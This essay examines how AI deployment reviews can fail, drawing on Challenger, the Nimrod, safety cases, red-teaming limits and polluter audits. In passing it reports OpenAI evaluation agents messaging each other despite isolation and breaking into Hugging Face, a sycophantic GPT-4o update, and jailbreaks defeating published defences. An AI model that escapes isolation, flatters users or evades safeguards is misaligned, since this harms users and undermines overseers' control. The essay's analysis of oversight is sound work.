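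Vaughan calls what went wrong at NASA the normalization of deviance. When a flight returned with unexpected O-ring damage, engineers acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return then made similar or slightly worse damage look acceptable. On this account, NASA came to regard a dangerous flaw as normal through the reviews themselves.

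Critics think this lets the managers off too lightly. Charles Perrow, also a sociologist of accidents, argued in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had substituted culture for power, since managers had overruled engineers who objected. Allan McDonald, Morton Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept supporting the recommendation not to launch, and later said that some people at both organisations had been untruthful after the disaster. Others suspect that Thiokol's managers were worried about a new booster contract.

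Vaughan's definition of misconduct is also open to challenge. If misconduct requires a broken rule, a manager who wrongly overrules an expert without breaking one is innocent by definition. Her account seems more convincing for the years when both engineers and managers accepted growing damage than for the last evening, when the engineers had not accepted the risk and their managers knew it.

The events before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 partly resemble both accounts. Staff had noticed in May that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance, according to Not For Private Gain. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three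 days later. One employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This sounds like normalization, but a critical campaign group selected these details, and nobody outside the company knows what else the responders considered.

### What a tester's unease is worth

Probability theory gives a way to compare a tester's unease with a good test result. Suppose that 10 percent of updates have a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of flawed updates and 20 percent of sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, testers would feel uneasy about 60 of the 100 flawed ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy therefore has a 60 in 240, or 25 percent, chance of being flawed, up from 10 percent.

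Now suppose an update that made testers uneasy also passes a test that flawed and sound updates both pass 90 percent of the time. Of the 240 updates, 54 flawed ones and 162 sound ones pass. The chance that a passing update is flawed is 54 in 216, or 25 percent, the same as before the test. Passing is therefore no evidence that the flaw is absent, however precise the score.

What counts is how much likelier a result is for a flawed update than for a sound one. In terms of odds, the starting chance is 1 to 9. Unease is three times as likely with a flawed update, so it multiplies the odds by three, to 1 to 3. Other evidence would move that 25 percent in different ways:

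| Evidence added to the first tester's unease | How often it occurs with flawed updates | How often it occurs with sound updates | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a test unrelated to the flaw | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Passing a test that catches most such flaws | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| Winning a user trial that rewards flattery | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| Unease from a second, independent tester | 60% | 20% | 50% |

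These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for OpenAI's testers. But the April evaluations probably resembled the first row, since none of them tracked sycophancy. The A/B test may have been actively misleading, because people like flattery and a sycophantic model could well do better in a trial that counts thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating to train the model, so the trial was likely to miss any fault that came from training on it. If so, the users' enthusiasm should have made the testers' warning more worrying.

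Even a 25 percent chance of a flaw doesn't settle whether to launch, because the decision also depends on how the harm of launching a flawed update compares with the harm of withholding a sound one, which no test result can establish. If launching and withholding are the only choices, withholding makes sense when the first harm is more than three times the second. Without the testers' warning, it would have to be more than nine times the second.

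OpenAI could also have delayed the launch while staff looked into the complaint. It was already working on sycophancy tests, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Existing tests might have missed this kind of flattery, since many check only whether a model echoes the user's opinions. Still, comparing the new version's answers with the old one's would have taken only a few days.

A concern may have no number simply because nobody has tried to measure it yet, and OpenAI did eventually measure a related one. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that at 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimates that, in difficult mental health conversations, an update to its later model GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards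 by 65 percent.

### The case against trusting unease

People remember the hunches that came true. OpenAI has not said how often its testers thought a sound update felt off, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the April warning showed skill or luck. Suppose 10 percent of updates are flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the flawed ones and 50 percent of the sound ones. Their unease would then raise the chance that an update is flawed only from 10 to about 12 percent.

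Plenty of evidence shows that experts' judgments can differ widely when they ought to agree. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. If testers' judgments of an AI update vary this much, its release may depend on who happened to test it.

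Judgment can also be biased in a consistent direction. Testers who have spent months with one version may dislike any change in its voice, and the April complaints were partly about tone and style. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which experts considered safer, some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. If OpenAI had based its decision on their unease, it would have kept the more dangerous model in use.

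The psychologist Paul Meehl made a more general case for formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on matters such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and found the rules about 10 percent more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only a small minority.

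Giving every uneasy tester a veto would make matters worse. If ten testers each feel uneasy about 20 percent of sound updates, independently of one another, the chance that none of them objects to a particular sound update is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. The company would block about 89 percent of its sound updates, including ones that fixed dangerous faults in the version already in use. Testers would also learn to keep minor doubts to themselves, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

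This is a strong case against letting intuition decide alone but a weaker one for ignoring it, because a formula can include people's impressions. A company could have its testers rate each update separately, before they talk to one another or see the scores, and record what later went wrong. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend a similar process, in which people judge independently and hold back intuition until the end. After enough updates, the company would know roughly how well its testers' unease predicted problems. It would learn less about the updates it blocked, unless it kept testing them.

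Formulas do best where there are many similar past cases with known outcomes and the measurements cover what matters, as in a routine update with a familiar kind of fault. Meehl recognised an exception, now known as the broken-leg case. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Testers' unease deserves most weight when they can point to something the tests don't cover, as the Model Behavior team apparently could. Meehl also warned that experts think they have found such exceptions too often, which is a good reason to ask testers exactly what bothers them and to check it before the launch.

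A tester may also object that a product is wrong without predicting that it will malfunction. For instance, a tester might think a company should not sell artificial friends to lonely teenagers even if the product works as designed. Meehl's studies don't apply to that objection, because they compared predictions with outcomes, and no later outcome would prove this tester right or wrong. The worry about noise still applies, since it would be arbitrary if such a product went on sale only because a different employee was on duty that day. A company can reduce that arbitrariness by having several people consider the objection and give their reasons, but not by waiting for someone to quantify it.

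## Safety cases as arguments for approval

A company that asks objectors for reasons needs a way to set out and check those reasons. A safety case does this for the reasons in favour of approving a system, so that someone else can look for weak steps in the argument. It is closer to ordinary moral reasoning than any other part of a deployment review, so it might seem the part least likely to turn into box-ticking.

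British regulators adopted safety cases partly to discourage box-ticking. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed their use in six industries, including nuclear power, railways and defence. Under the older approach, a company showed that a system was safe by meeting the regulator's technical standards. Critics said this led to bureaucratic safety management by people who might not properly understand the risks. With a safety case, the regulator sets goals and the company has to argue that it has met them. Critics have since said that safety cases encourage the same "tick-box" attitude.

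### The parts of a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a claim as a true-or-false statement about something, and evidence as material, such as test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. A safety case also has a stated context, meaning the conditions under which the claim should hold. A company that wanted to sell schools an AI tutor might write something like this:

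| Part | In the tutor's safety case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tutor is acceptably safe for pupils aged 13 to 17 |
| Context | Pupils use it on school accounts during lessons, and a teacher can read every conversation |
| Argument | The tutor could seriously harm a pupil by encouraging self-harm, producing sexual content or revealing private information, and the company has made each of these acceptably unlikely |
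| Evidence | Test results for each kind of harm, records from a term's trial in 12 schools, and figures on how fast teachers responded to alerts |

A low rate of bad answers in the self-harm test supports the claim only if the test conversations resemble what unhappy teenagers write, and somebody has to argue that they do. People are tempted to skip this argument because the evidence looks convincing by itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes a published AI example for putting evidence directly beneath the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning in between.

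A long argument can be weaker than it looks. If a safety case depends on ten independent steps, each 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 percent. A reviewer who checks the steps one at a time could reasonably approve each one and end up far too confident in the conclusion.

A safety case only has to show that a system is safe in its stated context. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system, usually around the parts its designer controls, and consider only the conditions it was designed for. They also tend to concentrate on intended use rather than deliberate misuse. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they miss risks that the company should answer for, and if they draw it too widely, the company has to answer for things it can't control. If pupils started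 using the tutor alone at midnight, its safety case would no longer apply, however good the evidence.

### The moral premise in "acceptably safe"

Suppose the evidence shows that the tutor will seriously harm no more than one pupil in 100,000 a year. To conclude that the tutor is acceptably safe, the company also needs the premise that this much harm is acceptable in return for whatever the tutor does for pupils, and no test result can establish that. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with not posing "unacceptable risk", which is a fair definition but replaces one moral term with another.

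People who write a safety case can take this premise from a threshold that someone else has set, which is a sensible division of labour if that person defended the threshold properly. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users, developers and others affected need to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate. A "risk owner" then accepts that risk or spends more on reducing it. The owner's acceptance doesn't make the risk acceptable if the owner had no right to accept it on behalf of the people who might get hurt.

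In one example, a developer trains a model on human feedback to make it less likely to help with weapons, and the risk owner accepts that this may also make it more sycophantic. This is more than a routine engineering trade-off because users can bear the risk of a decision the developer makes, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

British safety law gives the premise more substance by requiring a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The company can't stop just because the next precaution costs slightly more than it saves. Feakins and colleagues would apply this principle to frontier AI. They acknowledge that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would make the risk seem infinitely severe, and they think the principle eases this problem. It's hard to see how, since no finite cost would be disproportionate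 to preventing an infinite harm. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a tiny chance of disaster.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the aircraft, from 2004–05, had concluded that it was safe.

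Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturer had taken four years over the Nimrod safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The manufacturer had not properly dealt with 40 percent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

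*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone involved already assumes a system is safe, writing its safety case becomes clerical work. The assumption was also a poor one, since fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. Haddon-Cave uses Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance" to describe how people got used to the leaks.

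Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety" and found it in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. At an earlier inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, a former railway inspector similarly testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

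Some of this was closer to faking a review than to displacement. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented the work as finished without telling its customer how many hazards it had left open. The dangerous design was decades old, so the safety case didn't start the fire, but it may have changed what people thought they still had to do. Anyone who worried about the hot pipes in 2005 could have taken comfort in knowing that experts had just assessed the whole aircraft. Haddon-Cave thinks safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

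He still calls the method invaluable. He proposed keeping it but renaming safety cases "risk cases", to make clear that they were about "managing risk, not assuming safety". He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line crews a major role. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, engineers at the University of York, had similarly suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead of that "the system is safe".

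Renaming safety cases "risk cases" could change what counts as finishing the job. Finding no serious hazards counts as success when writing a safety case, but would look careless in a risk case. Still, a contractor could fill in either document mechanically. The Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues.

### Setting out to show safety

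In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the task of showing that a system is safe makes people prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes or wants to conclude. Such evidence is easy to find, because even a dangerous system works without an accident most of the time. Engineers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have done so, so Leveson thinks safety specialists add value by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

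Peter Wilkinson, who was advising the US Chemical Safety Board on the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, replied to Leveson's paper in a review with the same title, published on the Board's website. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why British and Australian regulators put so much emphasis on challenging offshore companies' safety cases. He adds that prescriptive rules share one of the weaknesses Leveson identifies, since following a rule doesn't prove that a system is safe either. In response to Leveson's comparison with the US Navy's nuclear submarines, he argues that detailed rules are possible for a few similar classes of submarine under one organisation, but not for the great variety of oil rigs that different companies operate.

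They also disagree about accidents. Britain began requiring safety cases offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that the paper gives no source for this and that the published data don't support the claim. But the North Sea statistics Wilkinson points to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules changed, so they can't show whether the rules affected accident rates. Major disasters are also probably too rare for a simple count to settle the question.

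Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by Vectra, a consultancy, for the British regulator. It found "good support" for the view that the rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards, and that in some instances the company had never before thought about its operations so rigorously. Views were mixed on whether safety culture had improved.

Wilkinson isn't a neutral judge, having worked on Britain's offshore regime and been the principal architect of Australia's regulator, but the point about challenge seems right. An author's bias does less damage if a capable regulator can refuse the safety case. But a reviewer can fail to provide that challenge. *The Nimrod Review* criticised the project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, for endorsing the safety case without checking it properly. Leveson's alternative has its own bias, since a person whose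 job is to find danger can nearly always find some, and somebody still has to judge when the search has gone far enough.

### Confidence without knowledge

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on whether safety cases improve safety and concluded that the evidence is "poor". The main study they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own methods. Accounts of big projects that used safety cases were little more than detailed anecdotes. A controlled comparison would be very expensive, because a company would have to do the same safety work twice in different ways. All three work at York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so they are unlikely to be biased against it.

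Researchers have not established whether safety cases work, but the same is true of most other safety activities, because the effects are so hard to measure. Habli and colleagues don't conclude that safety cases fail. For them, the useful question is whether a company gets more safety by spending its money on a safety case or on an alternative, such as following detailed engineering standards. They also want researchers to study how safety cases might help. If the main benefit is that engineers understand their system better by writing one, a company that automated the writing could produce the document without that benefit.

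A safety case could also make people more confident without teaching them much. Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander's *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that raise confidence by more than the knowledge gained can justify. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers may work hard on an analysis and believe the result even though the analysis was never likely to reveal a problem.

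Approval is weak evidence that a system is safe if reviewers approve nearly every safety case. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of proposed systems are unsafe, and reviewers approve the safety cases for 98 percent of the safe systems and 95 percent of the unsafe ones. Approval then lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only from 20 to 19.5 percent. If reviewers instead approved half of the unsafe systems and the same share of safe ones as before, approval would lower that chance to about 11 percent. An outsider who read one approved safety case from each scenario might not be able to tell which approval was stronger evidence of safety.

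A record of refusals and redesigns would be more informative. If a company has written 50 safety cases and never refused an approval or changed a design because of one, either its systems were already excellent or writing the cases uncovers very little. Outsiders can rarely check, because companies usually keep safety cases confidential.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Joshua Clymer and three co-authors brought the method to advanced AI in March 2024 with *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which proposed four main kinds of argument. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do great harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Buhl and colleagues published their own proposal that October. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases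 a research priority the same year, and its researchers have since drafted examples, including an argument that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Both 2024 papers justified the idea by its use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI developers borrow the name without the techniques. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step in showing that. Work on AI safety cases has mostly concentrated on the decision to release, where the argument is that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing badly wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues also question limiting safety cases to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model with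 wrongly specified goals becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides.

Lee and colleagues doubt that the traditional method is sufficient for AI. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training it. A company may also rely on another developer's model, which can change without notice after the safety case is finished. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for such situations, including one for showing that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The templates should make safety cases easier to write and compare. They could also encourage the repetitive, mechanical documents that Haddon-Cave complained about, especially if people fill in the headings before thinking about the system.

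Other critics think the whole approach is premature. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a developer must halt development unless it can convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

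Taken literally, the rule would have the opposite effect, because every dangerous model would have to wait if nobody could write a convincing safety case. Westover predicts that auditors won't apply it literally. That is plausible after the Nimrod, though most of the institutions involved don't exist yet. Ideally, Westover would have a competent team weigh everything at each point and decide how much AI research to allow, but concedes that it isn't feasible to get agreement on this or write it into law. Westover instead suggests blunt limits, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Companies would fight those limits too, but an inspector could check a model's age much more easily than the quality of an argument.

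OpenAI is working towards safety cases anyway. Its initial guidelines, published in September 2026, concern frontier training, which partly answers the complaint that safety case authors concentrate on finished models. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, under safety measures it described in November, according to 日本時事新聞.

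How much that promise is worth depends on who judges the evidence. The arrangements vary a good deal:

| Setting | Who writes the case | Who reviews it | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore oil and gas | The operating company | The safety regulator | The regulator |
| The Nimrod | The manufacturer | The Ministry of Defence's project team, with an outside adviser | The ministry |
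| OpenAI's existing reviews | Its own staff, as safety reports | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership, or the board |
| The rule Westover criticises | The developer | Outside auditors | The auditors |

At OpenAI, as with the Nimrod, the organisation that wants to use the system also decides whether the argument for it is good enough. Outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce now work within the company under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, among other things. Ignoring their criticism could embarrass OpenAI, but the company describes their job as evaluation and still makes the decision itself.

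### Adding ethics to the case

Some researchers want to put the missing moral question into the safety case itself. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023), by Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues, sets out an argument whose main claim is that using a system in a particular setting would be ethically acceptable. That claim has to be supported under four principles familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Transparency has a supporting role. The paper's example is an imaginary robotaxi service in a city centre.

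Christopher Burr and David Leslie make a similar proposal in *Ethical assurance* (2023), with more emphasis on involving affected people in discussion throughout a project. For the school tutor, an ethics case might add these claims:

| Added claim | What the company might offer as evidence | What a critic might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: pupils learn more with the tutor than without it | Higher marks after a term | Pupils may be handing in the tutor's work |
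| Fairness: no group of pupils bears much more risk than the others | Similar results for boys and girls and for native and non-native speakers | The trial included too few pupils with a history of self-harm to show their risk |
| Consent: families agree freely | Signed forms from 98 percent of parents | A pupil who refuses has to sit alone with a worksheet |

This would be an improvement on a safety case. A reviewer could reject a tutor that is harmless but teaches nothing, because recording children's conversations for no benefit is hard to justify. Testers could also raise moral objections. A tester who thinks a company shouldn't sell artificial friends to lonely teenagers can find nothing to dispute in a safety case for a companion that works as designed, but could dispute the claim that it is good for the teenagers.

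A safety case could still become paperwork. The last row of the table requires a moral judgment about whether a signed form amounts to free consent. That judgment belongs in the argument, which people are already tempted to skip, and a hurried reviewer may count the forms without considering whether consent was free.

The principles can also conflict. Excluding pupils with a history of self-harm might prevent most of the serious injuries, but it would deny those pupils whatever benefits the tutor offers. Porter and colleagues don't treat meeting each of the four principles separately as enough, because their justice principle requires whoever makes the safety case to defend how benefits and risks fall on different people. Somebody still has to judge whether that distribution is fair, since the diagram can only record the judgment.

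Leveson's objection is harder to meet for ethics than for safety. A person whose job is to show that a product is ethically acceptable will probably manage it, and no accident will prove them wrong. A broad approval is also easier to misuse than a narrow one. A spokesperson who cites an ethics case for the tutor can appear to have answered any question about it, including one about fairness, which a safety case plainly does not address.

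No published trial shows which of these effects is larger. Much probably depends on whether anyone is assigned to argue against approval. Clymer and co-authors suggested that regulators review risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases. That is a reason to use the term carefully, but only a weak reason not to hear from an opponent. For the tutor, pupils and parents could help write the opposing case, and they would probably raise concerns about the teacher's access to every conversation long before an engineer did.

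A company could also leave the verdict out of the safety case. Sujan and colleagues suggest that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out risks, rather than as a regulatory tool for showing that the risks are acceptable. The tutor's safety case would then state how many pupils the tutor is likely to harm, which ones, how uncertain the estimate is, and what else the school could do with the money. Whoever approved the sale would have to give and sign their own reasons for thinking it worth the harm.

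## What red-team checklists and audits can certify

Most AI safety cases depend partly on the claim that testers looked for a problem and did not find one. The testing could have been an afternoon's work by contractors or six months of attacks by specialists. The strength of the claim as evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find the problem if it existed.

### Scope, access, time and payer

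Before a red-team exercise or an audit begins, somebody has to decide which version to examine, which harms to look for and what will count as finding one. A team hired to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot is unlikely to report that it flatters people with delusions. Results also go out of date when the product changes. For example, red-teaming GPT-4o before its launch could reveal little about the sycophantic update of April 2025.

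Within that scope, testers can find only what their access and time allow. Red-teamers may get only the public version of a model, or they may get a version without its safeguards. An auditor may interview managers and read policies without ever seeing the system running. A company that chooses and pays its own examiner can hire a more lenient one the next year.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six published exercises, five on systems from OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Anthropic, and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. The teams were of three kinds:

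| Team | Time and access | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Two exercises lasted six to seven months; some experts got a model without safeguards | Harms outside the experts' fields |
| Crowdworkers or conference visitors | About 30 to 50 minutes a task, with no access to the model's inner workings | Harms that take a long conversation to bring out |
| Other language models | As many prompts as the computing budget allows | Bad answers that the automatic grader does not recognise |

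All three would tick a single checklist box for "red-teaming completed", so Feffer and colleagues propose a longer list of questions. Before the exercise, a company would have to state what level of risk it would accept. Afterwards, it would have to report how much time and money the exercise took, who will fix the problems and how anyone will check that the fixes work.

### The rule of three

A clean result sometimes supports a definite upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and testers examine *n* conversations picked at random from real use. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *pn* must be about 3, so *p* is about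 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random trials without a failure | Failure rate the trials cannot rule out | Failures this would mean in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true failure rate may be far lower. The 95 percent means that a chatbot that failed more often than the limit would have less than a one in 20 chance of getting through the trials without a failure, not that this chatbot has a 95 percent chance of being safe.

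The imaginary companion chatbot discussed earlier seriously harmed one person for every 100 million messages. To show that the rate was no higher than that, testers would need about 300 million random messages with no failures. This holds only if they recognise every failure they see. If an automatic grader misses half of them, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

The formula is the same for every kind of failure, but whether 300,000 failures would be tolerable depends on what they are. A company could accept 300,000 clumsy jokes, but not 300,000 conversations in which its product encouraged somebody to commit suicide.

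### Attacks are not a random sample

Red-teamers look for conversations where they expect the system to fail. These aren't a random sample of ordinary use, so applying the rule of three to the number of attempts doesn't bound the failure rate in ordinary use.

A red team chooses what to test, which can make it much better or much worse than a random test. Suppose a chatbot will have a billion conversations, one in 1,000 of them with a person in a mental health crisis, and that it responds dangerously in 5 percent of those. That makes 50,000 dangerous conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would include about ten people in crisis, and there is a 61 percent chance that testers would see no dangerous response at all. A red team that thought to simulate 100 crisis conversations would have a less than 1 percent chance of missing the problem, but a team that used 10,000 attempts to ask for bomb-making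 instructions would never find it.

Time limits can push testers towards easy failures. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers with limited time kept returning to one easy kind of harm and left others unexplored. Repetition also inflates the count of attempts. If testers reword one request 10,000 times and the model refuses every version, they have still learned little about how it handles other requests.

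Deliberate attackers make matters worse because they don't behave like a random sample either. If each attempt to get round a safeguard has a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then publish the method, and a failure that testers considered rare can become common within days.

One successful attack proves that a system can fail, but a clean result shows only that the testers, with the access and time they had, did not make this version fail in the ways they tried.

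### What AI red-teaming has established

When Feffer and colleagues published their paper in January 2024, the US government had recently made red-teaming a central part of its AI policy. They accepted that red-teaming could be useful, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verged on "security theater".

Their six exercises partly support both halves of that judgment. Every exercise uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But none led a company to withhold its model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had dealt with the problems. The paper warns that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping process" in which a company cites the exercise as assurance without disclosing what it found or fixed.

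The record of releases doesn't reliably show how often red teams stop a product. Companies have little reason to publish a red-team report on a product they abandoned, so a search for published reports would mostly turn up products that went ahead. Developers may also have fixed the worst faults first. Still, Feffer and colleagues give a plausible reason why red teams seldom stop a release. Conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to block it.

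A survey of 104 research papers found that 69 dealt only with outputs that people may not agree are harmful, such as hate speech or violent images. Only 19 dealt solely with failures that the survey treats as unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. Where people disagree about what is harmful, somebody has to make a moral judgment before testers can count a failure.

Later results show the risk of relying on a clean test. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of a new safeguard without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question. The next month it invited the public to attack a revised version, and in about a week one participant found a universal jailbreak. The original result may have been accurate for the early version, but it did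 not carry over to the revised one.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had let almost nothing through in their designers' own tests, but most now failed more than 90 percent of the time. The designers had mostly tested against fixed lists of known attacks, which don't adapt to the defence as a real attacker would.

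Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red-teaming works. The company's testers try to imitate real attacks on a whole product rather than examine the model alone. This is an improvement because a harmless model can become dangerous once a product gives it access to someone's email.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes AI red-teaming for still concentrating on technical flaws in models. In the older military sense, red-teaming means thinking critically about whether a proposed solution suits a complex problem. A red team working in that tradition could ask whether a company should sell a companion chatbot to teenagers at all, but few developers ask their testers to consider that question.

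People can avoid being misled by a clean result if they treat it as limited evidence. OpenAI did this when it classified Astra as a Critical cyber risk despite Irregular's reassuring tests.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own examiners comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had to pay a private firm for a yearly audit. The firm visited three times and measured pollutants in the air and water. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed suitable degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

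Regulators, auditors and factory managers all told the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that pollution audit results were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they hadn't taken.

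The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The rest got four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings again, without warning.
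4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants just under the limit, at between three-quarters of it and the full limit, while the engineers found 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

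The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants where they had the new terms, so the improvement is unlikely to have come merely from attracting better auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still put 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent when engineers measured again.

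The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punished most severely, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed and doesn't reflect most of the reform's benefit.

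Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. J-PAL, the research centre with which the four economists are affiliated, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

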